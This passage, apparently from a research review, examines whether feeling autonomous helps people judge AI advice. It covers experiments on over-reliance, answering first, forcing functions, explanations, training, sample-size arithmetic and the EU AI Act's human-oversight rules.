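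| Pham and colleagues | Neither | Measured trust | Self-rated decision quality |

None of these studies varied both empowerment and calibration and then scored the decisions. The experiment by Tost and colleagues comes first because it changed how people felt and gave them a reason to treat advisers differently. The result was unfavorable to the hypothesis, since people who recalled having power did not listen more to the better adviser. However, the advisers were human, and concerns about one of the researchers cast doubt on the data. As Salvador describes it, the money-game experiment came closer to the predicted pattern, but its advice was unrelated to the truth.

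*Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, a master's thesis by Roos (2025) at the universities of Turku and Tilburg, tests the hypothesis less directly than it appears to. Its 163 participants worked without AI, with a strongly worded recommendation, or with AI advice that had no explanation, a short one or a detailed one. Trust in AI moderated the effect of these conditions on appropriate reliance, and people with very high trust made less accurate decisions.

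That fits the general idea that too much trust does harm. But the conditions varied the advice, and none was meant to make people feel more capable or autonomous. The moderator was how much people trusted the AI, regardless of whether it deserved that trust. Each condition also had only about 33 people, which is few for testing whether an effect differs between kinds of people.

Roos also found that automation bias and algorithm aversion accounted for part of the effect on appropriate reliance. These biases are, by definition, close to over-reliance and under-reliance, so this explanation, too, may partly restate the outcome.

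Surveys of perceived decision quality provide less direct evidence. In *Beyond Adoption Intention*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 business professionals in Vietnam who used reports and dashboards but had no technical background. Those with more trust in AI-assisted analytics also rated their own decisions as more timely, better informed and more in line with their organization's goals. The researchers note that these ratings are perceptions, not measured performance.

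Such ratings can go up while decisions get worse. In one of the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with access to AI gave fewer correct answers but felt surer, so they would probably also have rated their answers as better informed.

Feeling competent mostly means believing that one makes good decisions, so a survey that finds a link between feeling empowered and perceived decision quality has measured nearly the same feeling twice. And because people answer all the questions in one sitting, anyone who is enthusiastic about technology, or just inclined to agree with statements, will score high on everything.

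### A decisive experiment

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds. One fund strictly dominated the other, so there was no good reason to pick the worse one. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants choosing it by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points.

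The chatbot influenced participants just as much when they were told that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. They apparently made little use of this reason to be suspicious, so training could help considerably.

A researcher could turn this into a test of the hypothesis by randomly dividing participants in three separate ways. The first division would change how autonomous they feel. Half would read that the chatbot is there to help them make their own decision, and half that it has worked out which fund they should buy. Everything else would stay the same, including the advice and the freedom to ignore it. Letting people use their own phones would be a worse method, since phones also seem to change what people want.

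The second division would vary how well participants' trust in the chatbot is calibrated. Everyone would practice on 20 pairs of funds and learn after each one whether their own choice was right. Half would also see whether the chatbot had been right and what it had missed, for instance that it tends to overlook exit fees. Because both halves would practice choosing funds, their skill at choosing without advice should differ less than if only one half practiced.

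The third division would vary how often the chatbot is right when it contradicts a participant's first impression, perhaps 60 percent of the time for half the participants and 90 percent for the rest. This is necessary because, by the earlier arithmetic, overruling more advice can improve decisions when the AI is mediocre but worsen them when it is excellent.

Participants would then choose one fund from each of several new pairs and keep part of what the chosen fund earned. The researcher would use short questionnaires to check that the messages had changed how autonomous participants felt, and whether they had also changed how competent participants felt. Some participants would record an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that the researcher could calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The others would skip this step, because answering first might make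 people less willing to change their minds.

The competing explanations predict different results:

- If calibration is a moderator, feeling autonomous will raise earnings more among the trained participants than among the others, or raise them only there.
- If calibration is a mediator, feeling autonomous will make even untrained participants better at telling good advice from bad, and their earnings will rise as a result.
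- If feeling autonomous only changes how much advice people accept, its effect will depend mainly on how accurate the chatbot is, whether or not they had the training.

The clothing shoppers had information about themselves that the AI lacked, which may be why autonomy helped them. This is worth testing by also showing participants a fact that the chatbot lacks, such as an upcoming fee change, in half of the choices. If feeling autonomous helps only in those choices, the benefit depends on private knowledge, and the results from clothing stores will not carry over to questions on which the AI already has all the facts.

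### Why it would need so many people

Testing whether an effect differs between groups takes far more participants than testing whether it exists. Suppose N people are divided equally between two conditions, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ in each. The typical chance error in the difference between the two average scores, called the standard error, is 2σ/√N.

The interaction between autonomy and training is the effect of autonomy among trained people minus its effect among untrained people. Each estimate uses only half of the participants, and the errors in both add to the uncertainty, so the standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of a main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

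The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in 2018 that detecting an interaction often takes 16 times as many participants as detecting a main effect. An interaction as large as the main effect would take four times as many, but he assumed that the interaction is half as large, which multiplies the number by four again. This assumption is reasonable when a treatment helps everyone and helps some people more.

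For example, suppose participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a five-point main effect would take about 280 people. Detecting a five-point interaction would take about 1,130, and a 2.5-point interaction about 4,500. The experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* had 309 participants on average. With 309 people in a two-by-two design, the researcher could reliably detect only interactions of nearly ten points or more.

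The interaction could be larger than the average effect here, contrary to Gelman's assumption. In the model's invented example, empowerment harmed one group and helped the other, so the interaction was 20.5 points and the average effect was less than two. A study could detect an interaction that large with fewer than 70 people, but would need thousands to detect the average effect. However, a few minutes of messages and training are unlikely to produce effects that large.

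A study that measures calibration beforehand instead of assigning it would need even more participants. If half of the variation in people's test scores is luck, it would need about twice as many.

A study needs fewer participants when it compares each person with themselves. Hunsicker and colleagues calculated that 162 people would be enough to detect a small interaction between explanations and accuracy, partly because every participant saw both accurate and inaccurate scores. The fund experiment could likewise show everyone both good and bad advice. It could not easily vary autonomy or training within each person, since people who have learned that the chatbot overlooks exit fees can't unlearn it for the second half.

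### Decisions without a right answer

Many decisions people bring to an AI have no correct answer that a researcher can look up. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that most measures of reliance assume there is one, and that measures for generative AI remain largely unexplored.

A researcher who doesn't know an investor's preferences can still identify some mistakes. If two funds track the same index and provide the same service, buying the more expensive one is a mistake whatever the investor prefers. This test works only when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect, so researchers can't use it to judge the harder choice between a safe fund and a risky one.

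People's later behavior can also serve as a standard, as returns did in the clothing store. Researchers can also ask people to write down what matters to them before they see any advice, then check whether their choice fits the list. A shopper who wanted something warm and comes home with a linen jacket may have relied too much on the mirror's advice. She may also have discovered that she likes linen, so a mismatch is a reason to ask her about her choice, not proof of a mistake.

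Researchers can also examine the recommendation itself. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate", which rates how widely a language model's recommendation holds up when the question changes. Suppose a hospital manager asks a chatbot which of two scheduling programs to buy. The certificate comes from four kinds of test:

- asking the same question several times
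- changing things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two programs
- adding detail, such as that the hospital is small
- moving to a broader or related case, such as a chain of clinics

If the chatbot changes its choice in either of the first two tests, the recommendation has no warrant, meaning no basis for relying on it. If the choice changes only when the manager adds detail, the warrant is conditional. If it changes only with the move to clinics, the warrant is basic, and if it stays the same in every test, the warrant is strong.

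Vardi and Sedoc tried this with 100 questions on 22 topics. For all seven models they tested, people agreed with each other more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant, and the link was statistically significant for six. This is encouraging, but people can agree on a wrong answer. A model that has learned a common prejudice will reproduce it however the manager words the question, and many people may share that prejudice.

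The certificate rates only the advice. To measure users' calibration, a researcher could compare how often they accept recommendations with strong warrant and how often they accept those with none, much as h − f compares how often they accept correct and wrong advice. Recommendations with conditional warrant would need separate treatment, because whether to accept them depends on the user's situation. If the chatbot recommends one program in general but the other for small hospitals, the manager of a small hospital should reject the general recommendation, while the manager of a large one may be right to accept it.

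## Designs that give users control and help them judge advice

A hospital has to choose how its nurses will see the tool's ratings before a decisive experiment is available. It might require them to record their own judgment first, show reasons beside each rating, or train them and then let them use the ratings on their own. Any of these could affect how autonomous and competent the nurses feel, how well they tell good ratings from bad ones, and how often they make the right decision.

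Most studies have measured only one or two of these three effects, and an improvement in one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the others.

### Answering before seeing the advice

People who see an AI's answer first may never form their own. If a tool rates a patient's risk as low, for example, a nurse may notice the steady blood pressure and overlook the rising pulse. Recording her own rating before seeing the tool's makes her read the chart and shows her when the two ratings differ. It might also make the decision feel more like her own.

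Some research supports this reasoning. Spillner and colleagues describe two studies. In one, veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often. In the other, answering first improved the joint performance of people and AI. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) cites two more studies, in which people gave algorithmic recommendations much more weight when they saw them before deciding.

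The experiment by Spillner and colleagues, in which people predicted whether students would graduate, had the opposite result. About half of the 298 people who finished it saw the AI's prediction right away. The others made their own prediction first, then saw the AI's and decided again. Those who answered first had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting wrong advice, which would raise an acceptance rate of 50 percent to 61 percent.

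Lack of effort doesn't easily explain this, because people who didn't care about the outcome would probably have kept their first answer. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants who had already put thought into a prediction were more open to the AI's prediction, but they did not test this.

Another explanation is possible because their measure of over-reliance includes mistakes that participants made before seeing the advice. Suppose a participant predicts that a struggling student will graduate, and the AI makes the same mistake. She has already committed to an answer and the AI agrees with it, so she has little reason to look again. Someone who sees the AI's prediction before forming her own might still notice the student's failed exams. If this explanation is right, answering first strengthens mistakes that people share with the AI, but it might still protect them when they disagree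 with it.

Spillner and colleagues also chose the AI's mistakes at random, so participants had no pattern to discover, even from the explanations that some of them saw. Participants got no feedback until the end. Thinking about a student beforehand could change how sure they were of their own prediction, but it couldn't teach them when to doubt the AI's. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may not hold for other mistakes.

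Relying too much on the AI did not necessarily make decisions worse. People who answered first were right 67 percent of the time before they saw the advice. Across all groups, 73 percent of final decisions were right, which matched the AI's own accuracy. Those who answered first may have accepted slightly more advice overall (p = 0.06), which helps when the AI is more accurate than its users. Spillner and colleagues think this may be why earlier studies found that answering first improved performance.

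Participants' stated trust correlated only weakly with how often they agreed with the AI (0.25), accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in agreement. People who felt they knew little about the subject trusted the AI less than others but relied on it just as much. Trust was higher with explanations than without them among people who answered first (3.34 versus 3.20 on a five-point scale), but lower among the others (3.09 versus 3.25). Explanations had no detectable effect on over-reliance.

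Answering first took about ten extra seconds per student, which staff on a busy ward may not be able to spare for every patient. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first answer only in low-confidence cases. They did not measure how autonomous or competent participants felt, so the experiment can't show whether answering first makes people feel more in control.

### Making people stop and think

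Answering before seeing the AI's advice is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick, intuitive decisions so that people think them through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested them with AI advice. Their designs included making people answer first, delaying the AI's suggestion and showing it only on request.

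These functions reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

This is a problem for the hypothesis if it means people use advice best when they feel least empowered. But people can dislike a design without feeling incompetent. The nurse might resent having to look at the chart again and still feel surer of her decision afterward.

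Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulation by chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation. Seeing the complete solution reduced this reliance further, perhaps because it gave them more to check.

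Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared several designs in an experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions three times: alone, with an AI's suggestion, and with the suggestion plus one of six aids:

- a written explanation
- a picture marking what the AI had based its suggestion on
- confidence scores for both the AI and the participant
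- a request to rate one's own confidence and estimate the AI's
- questions from the AI, meant to prompt reflection
- a chart comparing the AI's past performance with the participant's

Participants needed some help judging the AI's advice, since they accepted wrong advice at about the same rate as correct advice. In 481 cases, their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and they ended up right in 200 of these (42 percent). In 203 cases, their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and they ended up wrong in 94 (46 percent). Across these 684 cases, they ended up right in 309, while always following the AI would have made them right in 481.

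Participants became more accurate when they saw confidence scores. Rating their own confidence or answering reflective questions did not detectably help. Chen and colleagues contradict themselves about whether written explanations or pictures helped. With only 18 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The aid also always came last, so some of the improvement may have come from having another chance to think.

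The measure closest to felt competence was a rating of "confidence and understanding". It was highest among people who saw written explanations and significantly lower among those who had to rate their confidence or answer the AI's questions. These prompts to reflect apparently made people less sure of themselves without making them more accurate.

Reflection seemed more useful in Ren's experiment with Chinese students than in the diabetes experiment, perhaps because the students examined their own reasoning, while the questions in the diabetes experiment were about the AI's suggestions.

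### Explanations that people can check

An explanation can help people catch a mistake only if they check it, which takes effort. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a model by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weigh the mental effort of checking against the likely benefit. Suppose a tool rates a patient's risk as low because his pulse has been steady since noon. A nurse can check that at a glance. If the reason is a weighted combination of 40 readings, checking it may take longer than judging the chart herself, so she will probably ignore the explanation or accept it without checking.

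*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

Longer explanations may be worse than shorter ones. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

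Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, investigated why explanations can backfire. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half also saw how the car's features had influenced the AI's answer. The AI was originally right 98 percent of the time, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right in only half the cases.

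On average, each participant switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice lowered their scores by about 0.4 correct answers out of 12.

After the task, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who found the reasoning clearer also rated the AI more competent and responsible. People who rated the AI more competent or responsible abandoned right answers more often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people avoid the AI's mistakes, but also lead them to follow more wrong advice by increasing trust in the AI's competence and shifting responsibility to it.

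The part about responsibility is plausible. In Mosier's research, pilots who felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, and a nurse who blames the tool for a bad rating has less reason to check it. But the experiment gives little evidence for the whole sequence. The researchers varied only whether people saw explanations. Those who saw them found the AI's reasoning clearer, but they did not detectably trust it more, hold it more responsible or abandon more right answers. The correlation between seeing explanations and abandoning right answers was 0.105, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong in about one in seven samples of this size.

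The other links are correlations between people's decisions and what they said afterward. Someone who has followed an AI's advice many times may conclude that the AI was competent, or prefer to hold it responsible.

The evidence that clearer reasoning helps people avoid mistakes is also weak. People who found the AI's reasoning clearer abandoned slightly more right answers. The relationship reversed only after the researchers adjusted for trust and responsibility. Because clarity and trust were closely correlated (0.77), the adjusted result depends heavily on the minority of people who rated them very differently.

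Matschak and colleagues stress that trust and responsibility predicted harmful switches but not helpful ones. However, clarity had almost the same overall association with harmful switches (0.173) as with helpful ones (0.174). This would happen if people who found the AI clear accepted more of its advice but were no better at judging it.

Explanations may help more if they address a mistake the user is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's answer with the one the person would probably have given. For example, the nurse might read that the patient's pulse is up only because he has just been walking. Compared with explanations of the AI's answer alone, contrastive explanations improved people's decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate.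 People still relied on the AI too much. But if their skills keep improving, they should catch more of its mistakes, and they will have good reason to feel more competent.

Another approach lets people change the AI's work as well as inspect it. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which an AI broke a data analysis into subgoals and assumptions that people could edit. This made them better at checking and steering the results. For instance, a manager who disagrees with a forecast could find and change the assumption she thinks is wrong, which is more useful than only being able to reject the forecast.

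### Settings and second opinions

Zysk and colleagues tested whether people would use more advice if they, or someone else, had more control over the AI. They asked 181 people to imagine being team leaders and to rate how well three applicants suited a job. Participants then saw an AI's ratings and could revise their own.

| What participants experienced | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| The AI's ratings only | 0.06 |
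| Choosing the AI's priorities first | 0.30 |
| Ratings said to come from a colleague who used the AI | 0.25 |
| Ratings said to have been checked by an experienced colleague | 0.33 |

Only the checked ratings had a significantly greater influence than the AI's ratings alone. The researchers used a strict threshold of p < 0.0125 because they made several comparisons, and the effect of choosing priorities did not meet it (p = 0.023).

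Both kinds of control were simulated. The researchers had fixed the AI's ratings in advance, so choosing priorities did not affect them, and no colleague had checked them. If people gave the AI more weight because they could choose its priorities, they were responding to the appearance of control.

It makes sense to give more weight to advice that an experienced colleague has actually checked. But a hospital could display the same message beside unchecked ratings, and nurses would probably follow more of them, good and bad. The experiment did not measure how much control people felt they had or whether their final ratings were accurate.

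### Training and AI literacy

Training can teach people when an AI is likely to be wrong, but it can also make them feel knowledgeable without improving their decisions. Self-ratings of knowledge can't distinguish these outcomes. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), people who used an interactive tutorial on language models rated their own AI literacy at 3.56 on average before the tutorial and 3.77 after. A comparison group without the tutorial also rated their AI literacy higher afterward.

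In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 participants played the part of a language model in training. They reported higher AI literacy than the 133 people in a control group (55.2 versus 51.4). Trust fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, possibly because both had learned about AI's limitations. Lower trust could make their decisions worse if it led them to reject more correct advice than wrong advice.

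Even objective tests can give conflicting results about whether training has worked. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), people who took an AI course as part of a robotics training program improved significantly on quizzes about each unit but not on tests of general AI literacy. The groups were small (the first had 13 trainees), so the tests could have missed a real improvement. But people may also learn a course's content without becoming better at using AI in general.

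Evidence on how training affects behavior is mixed too. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson helped students regulate their use of a language model in a science task. But it also cites a 2025 preprint titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. The physicians in Pakistan also did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of AI training.

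In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, practice with feedback improved both people's accuracy and how well their confidence matched it. In the study by Cau and Spano, it improved neither among the people who worked without AI.

A hospital could have nurses practice on old charts with known outcomes, including some that the tool rated wrongly, and then test them on new charts. Comparing how often they accepted correct and wrong ratings before and after training would show whether they had learned to judge the tool or only felt that they had.

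### The legal power to override

A nurse who recognizes a bad rating still needs permission to reject it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
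- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must also confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them until December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as certain systems for courts and biometric identification, and until August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems on the market before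 the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

The July regulation also weakened the Act's requirement on AI literacy. Organizations that provide or use AI must now take measures to support their staff's literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

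A legal power to override a tool doesn't give people the ability to judge when they should. A warning about automation bias may make the nurse override the tool more often without helping her tell which ratings are wrong. If the tool is right in most cases where she disagrees with it, she will then make more mistakes.

Understanding the system's limitations could help the nurse more, if she learns specifics such as which drugs make its ratings unreliable. She also needs a screen that shows her what to check and enough time to read the chart. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also points out that the duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning appears on the nurse's screen, but it is harder to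 check whether she remembers it when she reads a rating.

The table compares what some of the main experiments measured and found.

| Design and study | Felt autonomy or competence | Discrimination | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first (Spillner and colleagues) | Not measured | People accepted more wrong advice, but the effect on correct advice is unclear | 73% of decisions were right across all groups, the same as for the AI |
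| Forcing functions (Buçinca and colleagues) | Users found the most effective designs cumbersome, which is only loosely related | People accepted less wrong advice | Improved |
| Reflective questions (Chen and colleagues) | Lower confidence and understanding than with written explanations | Not reported for each aid | No detectable improvement |
| Explanations of car prices (Matschak and colleagues) | Measured only the AI's competence and responsibility | No detectable effect on harmful or helpful switches | Measured through those switches |
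| Choosing the AI's priorities (Zysk and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured, only the weight of advice | Not measured |
| Practice with feedback (Ma and colleagues) | Confidence matched accuracy more closely | No clear improvement in choosing between answers | Improved, probably because people got better at the task |
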